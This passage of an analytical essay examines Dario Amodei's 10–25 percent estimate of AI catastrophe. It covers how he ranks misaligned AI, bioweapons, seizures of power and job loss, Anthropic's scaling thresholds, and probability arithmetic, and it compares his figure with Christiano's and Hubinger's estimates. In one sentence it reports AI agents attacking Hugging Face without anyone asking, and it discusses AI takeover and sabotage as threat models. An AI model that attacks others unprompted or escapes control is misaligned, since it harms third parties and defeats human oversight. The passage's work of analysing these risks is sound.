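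Mills linked this view to Amodei's remarks. In February Amodei had said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." *Machines of Loving Grace*, his optimistic 2024 essay, describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

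Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X. He opened by calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will (quoted in journalist Garrison Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, 2026). He wrote that a constant theme of his essays, which run to hundreds of pages, is the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. He added that no careful reader of his work could reasonably conclude otherwise (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026).

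Amodei argued that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he thinks the case against autocracy applies equally to rule by AI. His reasoning, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, is that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

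Amodei said that Axios had confused government by AI with AI that completes a particular task. He called the first "a terrible idea" and said his view of the second was "mixed", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as writing that more autonomy for AI in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives".

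Amodei nevertheless accepts that companies may need to slow or stop some deployments so that people can adapt to job losses, and that AI shouldn't build its successors with too little human supervision. He also accused rival chief executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

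The comparison with autocracy suggests that he would count a permanent, worldwide handover as a catastrophe, even if everyone lived comfortably under it. If he objects to efficient dictators because they take away self-determination, the same objection applies to a benevolent AI government. He probably didn't invent this position to answer Axios, since he was already worried about puppeted lives in January, ten months before the dispute. But "a terrible idea" doesn't indicate the scale of the harm. He also didn't say what he would think if a democracy voted to hand over power, which would be legitimate but end self-determination. A handover that people could reverse would presumably be much less serious.

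The line between governing and completing tasks is also less clear than he suggests. Distributing an economy's resources is closer to governing than to driving a car. People could also hand over one task after another to AI until they kept the formal authority but no longer understood what they were in charge of. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears something like this more than killer robots. Amodei's proposed limit on AI that builds its successors addresses part of the problem, since he worries that AI could otherwise advance faster than people can control or adapt to it.

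Lovely objects that Amodei is already failing his own test, because nobody voted to build a technology that can replace human labour in general, and Lovely doubts that any public would. This is a fair challenge to Amodei's appeal to legitimacy. His support for slower deployment doesn't fully answer it, because slower deployment only affects how the technology is introduced after companies have decided to build it. The objection also applies to the argument about wealth, since people could lose their influence through many business decisions without ever choosing to give it up.

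### The narrow and wide readings

On a narrow reading, the figure includes only misaligned AI, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. In the January essay, Amodei calls these three "security risks" and then asks what remains if we put them aside or assume someone has solved them. Semafor's summary of the essay also named only these three. Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as its examples of risk, but not job loss.

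His choice of examples is weak evidence that he excludes job loss, because the November examples also leave out dictatorship, which he surely regards as a catastrophe. His June proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models is weak evidence for the same reason. It covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not dictatorship or unemployment. A regulator can also test a model's knowledge of viruses much more easily than its effect on the labour market.

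The label "security risks" is better evidence, but it describes one kind of harm and doesn't show how large the other kinds could be. Just before he goes through all five categories, Amodei calls the situation "a serious civilizational challenge". His September essay also lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's serious risks, alongside loss of control and misuse. These passages support a wide reading, in which the figure also includes economic and indirect harms.

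The apparent link between jobs and Amodei's 25 percent figure from September 2025 comes from a Windows Central headline. Axios's own report on the jobs discussion doesn't mention the figure, so the link adds little support for the wide reading.

A reading between the two fits his words best. Temporary unemployment is probably outside the figure, since he thinks it fairly likely and can imagine it in a world that has also cured cancer. A permanent loss of influence for most of humanity, whether through concentrated wealth or a handover to AI, is much more likely to be included. The 2025 wording probably covers it, because hardly anyone would say such a future had gone "really, really well". The case is weaker for the 2023 wording, which set a stricter threshold, and the risks he named that July didn't include economic ones.

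## How he ranks the risks against one another

Amodei has never said which danger accounts for most of his 10–25 percent figure, but he has often compared one danger with another. When he ranks one above another, he may mean that it is more likely, would do more harm or would arrive sooner, or only that he worries about it more.

These don't always go together. Suppose one danger has a 10 percent chance of killing 10 million people, and another has a 1 percent chance of killing a billion:

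10% × 10 million = 1 million expected deaths

1% × 1 billion = 10 million expected deaths

Amodei's figure is a probability, so any catastrophe that reaches the scale of civilization counts once, however far beyond that scale it goes. The second danger adds less to the figure because it is ten times less likely, even though it would be reasonable to worry about it more. Ranking the risks by likelihood would therefore show the most about what makes up the figure, but nearly all of Amodei's comparisons rank them by something else.

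| Date | Comparison | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Bias and misinformation come first, then misuse of science, then AI that people can't control | Nearness |
| November 2024 | Abuse of power worries him more than loss of meaning, and perhaps more than AI autonomy | Worry |
| January 2026 | Seizing power worries him more than destruction by small groups | Worry |
| January 2026 | Biological attacks worry him more than cyberattacks or other weapons | Worry, based on severity and weak defences |
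| January 2026 | The Chinese Communist Party, then democracies, then other undemocratic countries with large datacentres, then AI companies | "Severity", used loosely |
| June 2026 | Cyber risks come first, then biological risks, then autonomy risks | Nearness |
| June 2026 | Biological weapons could threaten millions, and autonomous AI could threaten humanity itself | Severity |
| June 2026 | Severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, and much worse | Severity and difficulty |

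Amodei comes closest to ranking the risks by likelihood in January 2026, when he says that cyberattacks are "much less likely to kill people" than biological attacks. He is comparing the effects of attacks once someone launches them. He doesn't think cyberattacks are less likely to happen, since he points out that AI has already led some.

### Order of arrival

The three tiers of risk that Oreskovic reported from the Fortune conference in July 2023 are ordered by how soon they would arrive. Amodei divided the risks the same way for the Senate about two weeks later. The order is a poor guide to how harmful each tier would be. If anything, the later tiers would be worse, because he used the word "existential" only for the last one. He also advised against panicking about that tier yet, which suggests he thinks the alarm a danger deserves partly depends on how near it is. That is another reason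 not to read his alarm as a probability.

By June 2026, the tiers had moved much closer together. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the cyber risks were already real. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". In 2023, he had expected dangerous misuse in a couple of years and had given no date for AI that escapes control.

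The danger he placed third has produced a reported incident before the one he placed second. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, while nobody has reported a biological attack carried out with AI. This doesn't refute him, since he was presumably forecasting when models would become capable of serious harm, and the agents did little damage.

The June essay also separates two levels of severity. Amodei compares current AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people if companies design or run them badly. He thinks AI may later become more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety". In a footnote he gives severe biological risks as an example of what might then call for stricter rules. The 2023 figure covers the second level, or something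 near it, so most of what he wants regulators to deal with now would not be severe enough to count toward it.

### Seizing power and small-group destruction

In the January essay, Amodei ranks the risks most clearly at the start of the section on seizing power. He has just discussed what individuals and small organizations could destroy, and he writes that we should worry, "likely substantially more so", about the use of AI to wield or seize power. He hedges the comparison with "likely", and worrying more about a danger doesn't necessarily mean thinking it more probable.

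He ranks the risks mostly by how bad the outcome would be and how long it would last. He thinks a biological attack could kill millions or more, whereas a global totalitarian dictatorship would rule everyone and might never end. Someone could accept his ranking and still think the attack is several times as likely as the dictatorship.

The essay's footnote 29 looks like an argument for the ranking, but it explains something else: why he fears large actors when the danger is a seizure of power and small ones when it is destruction. Destruction needs only one success if an attack is much harder to defend against than to carry out, so the number of potential attackers matters most. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of carrying out an attack, then

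P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a million such people each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, the probability of at least one attack is about 63 percent. With two million people, it is about 86 percent.

The risk from weak actors who want power doesn't add up in this way. To seize power over the world, an actor has to overcome everyone else, and at most one actor can be stronger than all the others combined. The probability of a takeover therefore depends mainly on how strong the strongest actor is, and a million more weak actors would barely change it.

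In footnote 29, Amodei therefore identifies whom to watch, but not which danger is greater. The footnote also suggests that a remedy for one could worsen the other. Keeping powerful AI from the public would leave fewer potential attackers, but it would also concentrate AI in the hands of a few governments and companies. Amodei raises a version of this problem at the end of the essay, warning that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

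### Autonomy and the abuse of power

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei compared misaligned AI with human tyranny, probably the two dangers that most readers would expect to dominate the figure. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* opens with a clip in which Amodei says that he is optimistic about meaning but worries about economics and the concentration of power. He adds, "That's actually what I worry about more, the abuse of power."

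In the clip, he compares power only with meaning. In the full remark, near the end of the interview, he also said that the abuse of power may in some ways worry him even more than the autonomy of AI. He was thinking of autocracies, where a few people exploit many. Earlier in the interview, he had described catastrophic misuse and autonomy as the main risks and had not included the abuse of power. He may sort risks differently when he explains safety work than when he talks about what frightens him.

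In that spoken, hedged remark, he ranked the risks by how much they worried him. He doesn't seem to rank them often. In his 2025 interviews with Axios and CBS News, he named job loss, misuse and loss of control without putting them in order.

The January essay doesn't directly compare the two either. Autonomy comes first among its five categories, but the order seems to follow the argument. Each section assumes the previous problems are solved, and asking who might misuse an obedient AI makes sense only if the AI obeys. The essay's tone differs between the two, though. Amodei is "optimistic" about dealing with autonomy risks and says nobody knows for sure whether they will be a serious problem. AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and he wishes he believed the arguments against it.

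This is weak evidence that he thought tyranny was the more likely of the two. People can be terrified of something unlikely, and his optimism about autonomy depends on companies and governments doing things they might not do.

His handling of a conflict between the two dangers is slightly better evidence. He admits that taking time to make AI safe is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries. In January he proposed using chip controls to hold autocracies back for a few years. Democracies could use that lead to build AI more carefully, as long as they still went fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". He thus treated staying ahead as a fixed requirement and left only the remaining time for caution. This suggests that he puts tyranny first, but someone who thought misalignment was the likelier catastrophe could have reached the same policy. He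 believed that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped, so stopping wouldn't remove the risk of misaligned AI.

### Rankings within one kind of danger

Amodei is more definite when he compares dangers of the same type, and he ranks biology above every other area of misuse. In his June footnote on severe biological risks, he again puts them above cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage in biology and the catastrophe could be much worse. He kept this ranking after a year in which cyber was the more urgent problem, and after Anthropic had withheld a model because of cyber risk.

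Amodei wants people to treat mirror life as a "first-class risk" even though it "might seem unlikely". This is the best example of a gap between how concerned he is about a danger and how likely he thinks it is. If he judges other dangers the same way, a danger can rank high in his essays while adding very little to the 10–25 percent.

His list of actors who might seize power is harder to classify. He says it is "in order of severity", but he puts the Chinese Communist Party first partly because he thinks China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He then says he is "less worried" about undemocratic countries that only host datacentres, and he calls AI companies the "next tier of risk". He seems to use "severity" to mean something like the overall seriousness of a threat, including to some extent how likely it is. The list is the closest he comes to a ranking that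 bears on probability, but it only compares actors within one danger and doesn't show how that danger compares with the others.

### The dangers that Anthropic tests for

Amodei's actions might reveal more than his statements, and he has a large say in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary and sets the company's safety thresholds. As chief executive, he proposes changes with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board approves them. The two of them also decide whether each risk assessment is adequate.

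The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four capability thresholds. Two cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons. Another covers misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems. It applies once such an AI, if it aimed to, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

The last threshold is for AI that automates research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to speed up further. Anthropic says faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly, so this threshold concerns a multiplier of those threats more than a separate way for civilization to end.

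Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, even though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of them. The seizure of power appears only indirectly. The research threshold mentions fields such as weapons development and robotics, where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. For AI this capable, Anthropic also recommends controls that stop employees from using internal models to cause catastrophic harm, "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls would guard against one of the actors on Amodei's list, but the table includes no test of whether a government could use Claude to set up a dictatorship.

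The thresholds are better explained by what a company can measure in a model and act on than by how probable each risk is. If they reflected probability, Amodei would have to think tyranny was a minor risk, which contradicts almost everything he has written about it. A laboratory can check whether a model helps people plan a biological attack, but the danger of a dictatorship depends on who controls the model and which laws restrain them. Similarly, Anthropic measures automation only in AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess there than in other fields.

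A sensible company might test for the less likely of two dangers. If one danger has a 2 percent chance of happening and a good test exists for it, while the other has a 10 percent chance and no useful test, the company would test only for the first.

Anthropic says the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and those priorities have been fairly stable. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the version from 2023 and 2024, already lists autonomous research along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons of those four kinds of weapon.

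### The dangers that governments could block

In his June 2026 policy proposals, Amodei says outside experts should test the most capable models for four risks, and governments should be able to block or deter the release of models that fail. He insists that this power be limited to those four risks.

| Danger | Threshold in Anthropic's policy | Grounds for blocking a model in the June proposals |
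|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Yes | Yes, where it could accelerate the other risks |
| Seizing power | Only indirectly | No |
| Job loss and concentrated wealth | No | No |

In the policy framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) says it chose the four risks because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term". These criteria are mostly about how severe and how near the harm is. "Plausibly" requires some chance of harm, but a 1 percent risk could meet that requirement as easily as a 15 percent risk. The order of the four doesn't mean much either, since the framework starts with biological weapons and Amodei's essay starts with cybersecurity.

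The framework also covers much smaller harms than the figure does. It follows California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of 50 deaths. A cyberattack on a few hospitals might justify blocking a model even though the harm would be far below civilizational scale.

Seizing power and job loss are missing from the four because Amodei addresses them by other means, such as limits on the state's use of autonomous weapons and commercial data, and wage insurance for workers. He also proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them.

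A good reason for this division, though not one he gives himself, is that the government might also abuse AI. If it had a general power to block models to prevent tyranny, it could use that power tyrannically against companies that refuse to serve it, much as the Pentagon used its supply-chain powers against Anthropic after their dispute. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency in charge, such as requiring it to go to court before imposing a penalty.

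The proposals also had to persuade people. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described them as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A company facing such suspicions has reason to ask first for rules about dangers it can demonstrate, which may not be the most likely ones.

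In August remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei again sorted dangers by the kind of remedy they need. He grouped "cyber/bio/alignment risks" together and treated institutional limits on power as a separate aim of the same rules.

### How his emphasis has changed

In 2023, when Amodei first gave the figure, he talked mainly about biology and about AI that escapes control. Dictatorship became prominent in 2024, when he discussed AI-enabled repression in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October and told Fridman a month later how much the abuse of power worried him. In 2025, his warnings about jobs got the most attention. In his January 2026 essay, he ranked the seizure of power well above destruction by small groups.

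In 2026, Amodei again put misaligned AI at the forefront of his warnings. In January he said nobody knew for sure whether autonomy risks would be serious, but by June he thought serious ones might be near. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, he warned that a far more damaging attack could follow within a year. The same month, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that he considered the speed of AI development a "warning sign" and had said, "We need to slow down."

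Much of his ranking follows recent events. Cyber risk moved to the top of his list after Mythos Preview, and loss of control did so after AI agents attacked someone. Such events are good reasons to think a danger is closer than it seemed, and probably some reason to think it is more likely. The call to slow down suggests he now gives misalignment more weight relative to the race with China than he did in January, when he called a substantial slowdown untenable.

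But he hasn't withdrawn the January ranking, and nothing he wrote later in the year suggests that he has become less afraid of tyranny. In his June essay, he still warned of a "perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". Most likely, he is as worried about tyranny as before, and now worries about misaligned AI as much or nearly as much.

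## What shares of the figure his statements allow

Amodei's rankings don't show how much of the 10–25 percent belongs to each danger, and arithmetic can narrow this down only a little. Catastrophes can overlap, so the probabilities of separate causes don't simply add up. Suppose that two causes each have a 15 percent chance of producing a civilization-scale catastrophe:

| Relation between the two causes | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
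|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 15% + 15% = 30% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 = 27.75% |
| They always happen together | 15% |

Two catastrophes that each kill every human can't both happen, but a plague and a dictatorship could. A government might even use the plague as an excuse to seize power.

Three equally likely and independent causes would each need a probability of about 9.1 percent to produce a combined risk of 25 percent, or about 3.5 percent to produce one of 10 percent. But nothing Amodei has said suggests that he thinks the causes are equally likely.

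Unless the causes are assumed to be mutually exclusive or independent, only two limits are certain. No cause can be more likely than the total, and the separate probabilities must add up to at least the total, because their sum counts any overlap more than once. If three causes make up a figure of 25 percent, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 8.3 percent. With five causes, the minimum is 5 percent. These limits are loose and don't show which cause is most likely.

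### A calculation in the essay's own order

In the January essay, Amodei mostly discusses each danger as if the earlier ones were already solved, which suggests a way to set out the calculation.

Let *a* be the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Let *b* be the chance that small groups cause one if misaligned AI hasn't, and *c* the chance that someone seizes power on a catastrophic scale if neither of those has happened. Then

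total = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

With invented values of 8, 5 and 12 percent, this gives

1 − 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.88 = 23.1%

The three values add up to 25, but the total is only 23.1 because the later dangers count only in worlds that have avoided the earlier ones. Autonomy contributes 8 percentage points, destruction 4.6 and seizing power 10.5. If the calculation started with seizing power instead, and the dangers were independent, seizing power would contribute 12 points and autonomy only 7. Each danger's share therefore depends partly on the order of the calculation, even when the underlying estimates stay the same.

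"Solved" is also a stronger condition than the formula needs, because a world could avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI by luck. The AI in that world might still be unreliable, which could make it less useful to terrorists and dictators than the obedient geniuses Amodei imagines.

If the figure also covers economic and indirect harms, the formula needs another factor for them. If there were a 2.5 percent chance that most people would permanently lose influence even if the other three dangers were avoided, the total in this example would rise from 23.1 to 25.0 percent.

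Very different values give almost the same total. All the numbers here are invented:

| Misaligned AI (*a*) | Destruction by small groups (*b*) | Seizing power (*c*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 23.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 3% | 23.2% |
| 2% | 19% | 3% | 23.0% |
| 3% | 1% | 20% | 23.2% |

Amodei could have any of these four rows in mind and still give a range of 10 to 25 percent. He ranks seizing power above destruction, but even if that were a ranking by likelihood, it would rule out only the third row. Misaligned AI accounts for most of the total in one of the remaining rows and very little in another.

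### Why worry doesn't convert into probability

Amodei mostly ranks dangers by how much they worry him, which depends on both how likely a danger is and how bad it would be. He also says in the January essay that he is not stating how likely the risks are, that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines, and that some or all of the risks may never materialize.

Amodei doesn't follow this rule strictly. In the same essay, he says that if we act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good", which fits a 75 to 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. But those odds apply to all the dangers together and depend on people acting well, so they don't help divide the figure among them.

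A further difficulty is that, as Amodei says, reducing some of the dangers risks making others worse. His main example is the tension between building AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies. Suppose that building quickly means a 12 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and an 8 percent chance from a seizure of power. Building slowly halves the first to 6 percent but raises the second to 14. The chance of destruction by small groups stays at 5 percent:

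fast: 1 − 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 23.1%

slow: 1 − 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.86 = 23.2%

The total hardly changes, even though seizing power has replaced misaligned AI as the largest danger. So Amodei's acceptance of the old range in June 2026 doesn't show that he would still divide it the way he would have in 2023.

How much slowing down would help autocracies is disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. In the example, if Bauschard is right, slowing down might raise the chance of a catastrophic seizure of power only from 8 to 9 percent, and the total would fall to 18.7 percent.

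He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This suggests that *a* and *c* are not independent, because the more powerful an AI has to be to conquer the world for its owner, the harder it may be for the owner to control.

Amodei now seems to think the trade-off is less severe than he did in January. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He thinks coordinated slowing could provide this time without giving up the American lead. He still believes slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. So by his account, how much a year's delay improves safety also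 changes over time.

### A probability that depends on choices

In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risks depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make them "very small". This doesn't contradict his figure, but it suggests that the figure is partly a forecast of people's behaviour. For illustration, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if people choose well and 48 percent if they choose badly, and that both are equally likely:

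0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 48% = 25%

Someone else could agree about the 2 and the 48 but trust governments more, and so give a much lower figure. One could also doubt the 2, and Mowshowitz would presumably want an argument for it.

Choices can also make the dangers rise and fall together, since a careless industry is likely to be careless about both misalignment and bioweapons. In the example of two causes at 15 percent, each might have a 25 percent chance in a careless world and a 5 percent chance in a careful one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the total is 26.75 percent, slightly below the 27.75 percent for independent causes. If there is instead a trade-off, so that one danger is at 25 percent whenever the other is at 5, the total is 28.75 percent. These differences are tiny compared with those between the rows of the table above, so uncertainty about how the dangers interact matters much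 less than uncertainty about how large each one is.

### Christiano's separate estimates

One example of a breakdown is the 2023 post *My views on "doom"* by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. It gives separate probabilities for several events, some of which overlap. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent. He gave 46 percent to the broadest event, that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in that period.

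The components, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents as diagrams, fit together like this:

most humans die: 11% (takeover) + 9% (other causes) = 20%

ruined future: 22% (takeover) + 9% (other deaths) + 15% (other ways) = 46%

The 9 percent covers causes such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 15 percent covers mistakes people make during very rapid change, such as creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy". Adding 20, 22 and 46 would give a meaningless 88 percent, because deaths from a takeover would be counted three times.

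Christiano's p(doom) could be 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on what "doom" means. He also distinguishes takeover from mass death, and expects most people to die in only about half of takeovers. Amodei's scenarios allow for the same distinction, but he has given no probabilities for it.

There is no reason to think that Amodei shares Christiano's proportions. Scaled down to a total of 25 percent, they would give about 12 points to takeover, 5 to war or terrorism and 8 to other ways of ruining the future. The two men's categories also don't quite match. Christiano counts war between states under war or terrorism, while Amodei mostly treats it as a way to seize power.

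Christiano's numbers are rough (he told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure) and more than three years old. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to Axios, he still distinguished losing control from most people dying. He expects us to lose control permanently if we build superintelligence without better alignment, and says that most people *could* die if that happens.

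### Comparing the figure with Hubinger's

The same distinction matters for Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent for human extinction within a decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he gave it on X while supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn about the danger. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* adds that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself.

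Since Hubinger's number covers a narrower event than Amodei's and has a deadline, comparing the two requires knowing what fraction of the catastrophes Amodei has in mind are of Hubinger's kind:

P(extinction by AI within ten years) = P(catastrophe) × fraction that are extinction by AI within ten years

If Amodei's total is 25 percent, he agrees with Hubinger only if extinction makes up more than 40 percent of that total. That share seems rather high for someone who fears dictatorship as much as he does, but he has never said what the share is. If his total is 10 percent, he must be at least slightly more optimistic than Hubinger about extinction, because Hubinger's estimate for extinction alone is above 10 percent.

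### Whether a single number is worth giving

Some people who take the danger seriously think nobody should give such numbers. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), Isaac King argues that the term has become actively harmful. His first complaint is that the term is ambiguous. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or soon after someone builds superintelligence, and people who disagree about one of these may agree about another.

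King also thinks the numbers are unpersuasive, because most people find explicit probabilities strange, and attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. He points out that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without leading with probabilities. Finally, he complains that some people now give a high p(doom) to show which group they belong to.

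The ambiguity is the most serious problem with Amodei's figure. In one reply to King, two hypothetical people both think AI will very probably take power from humanity without killing everyone. One gives a p(doom) of 90 percent because he counts the loss of power, and the other gives 5 percent because he counts only everyone's death. They seem to disagree completely but expect the same future. A contributor to *Taboo P(doom)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes two people who give the same number but fear different futures. One fears that AI will kill everyone for their atoms, and the other fears a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. These futures plausibly need different remedies.

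The problem has grown as people have started worrying about more kinds of catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* notes that the different definitions gave similar answers when the standard scenario was a single AI rapidly taking over the world. Amodei's figure also covers terrorists and dictators, so the definition matters a great deal.

Another objection is that the numbers have no data behind them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says that Hubinger's 10 percent "sounds scientific" and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. She is right that nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from past cases, but that is no reason to think the chance is low, and a vaguer warning would have no more data behind it. Such numbers also easily lose their conditions when repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's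 "within the next decade" correctly, then restates his estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which cuts his ten years to about four.

The best argument for giving a number anyway is that words are even vaguer. "A serious risk" could mean 1 percent to one person and 50 percent to another. Amodei's figure shows that he thinks catastrophe is neither a negligible risk nor the most likely outcome, which separates him from both LeCun and Yampolskiy. It also lets people without technical knowledge challenge him, as Emily Chang did with her remark about boarding a plane, which she could not have made if he had only said he was concerned.

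Rough probabilities are also useful for deciding what to do, if they are about a definite event. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that "p(doom)" blurs takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable, but thinks people working to prevent an AI takeover should still have a rough estimate of how likely one is. The commenter constantly uses such estimates for narrower questions, such as how the risk changes if a responsible company has a three-year lead.

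A single total can help with decisions that affect all the dangers at once, such as how much a society should spend on AI safety. It is much less useful for choosing between alignment research, screening of DNA orders and limits on government surveillance. For that, people would need something like Christiano's breakdown, even if each number were only a guess.
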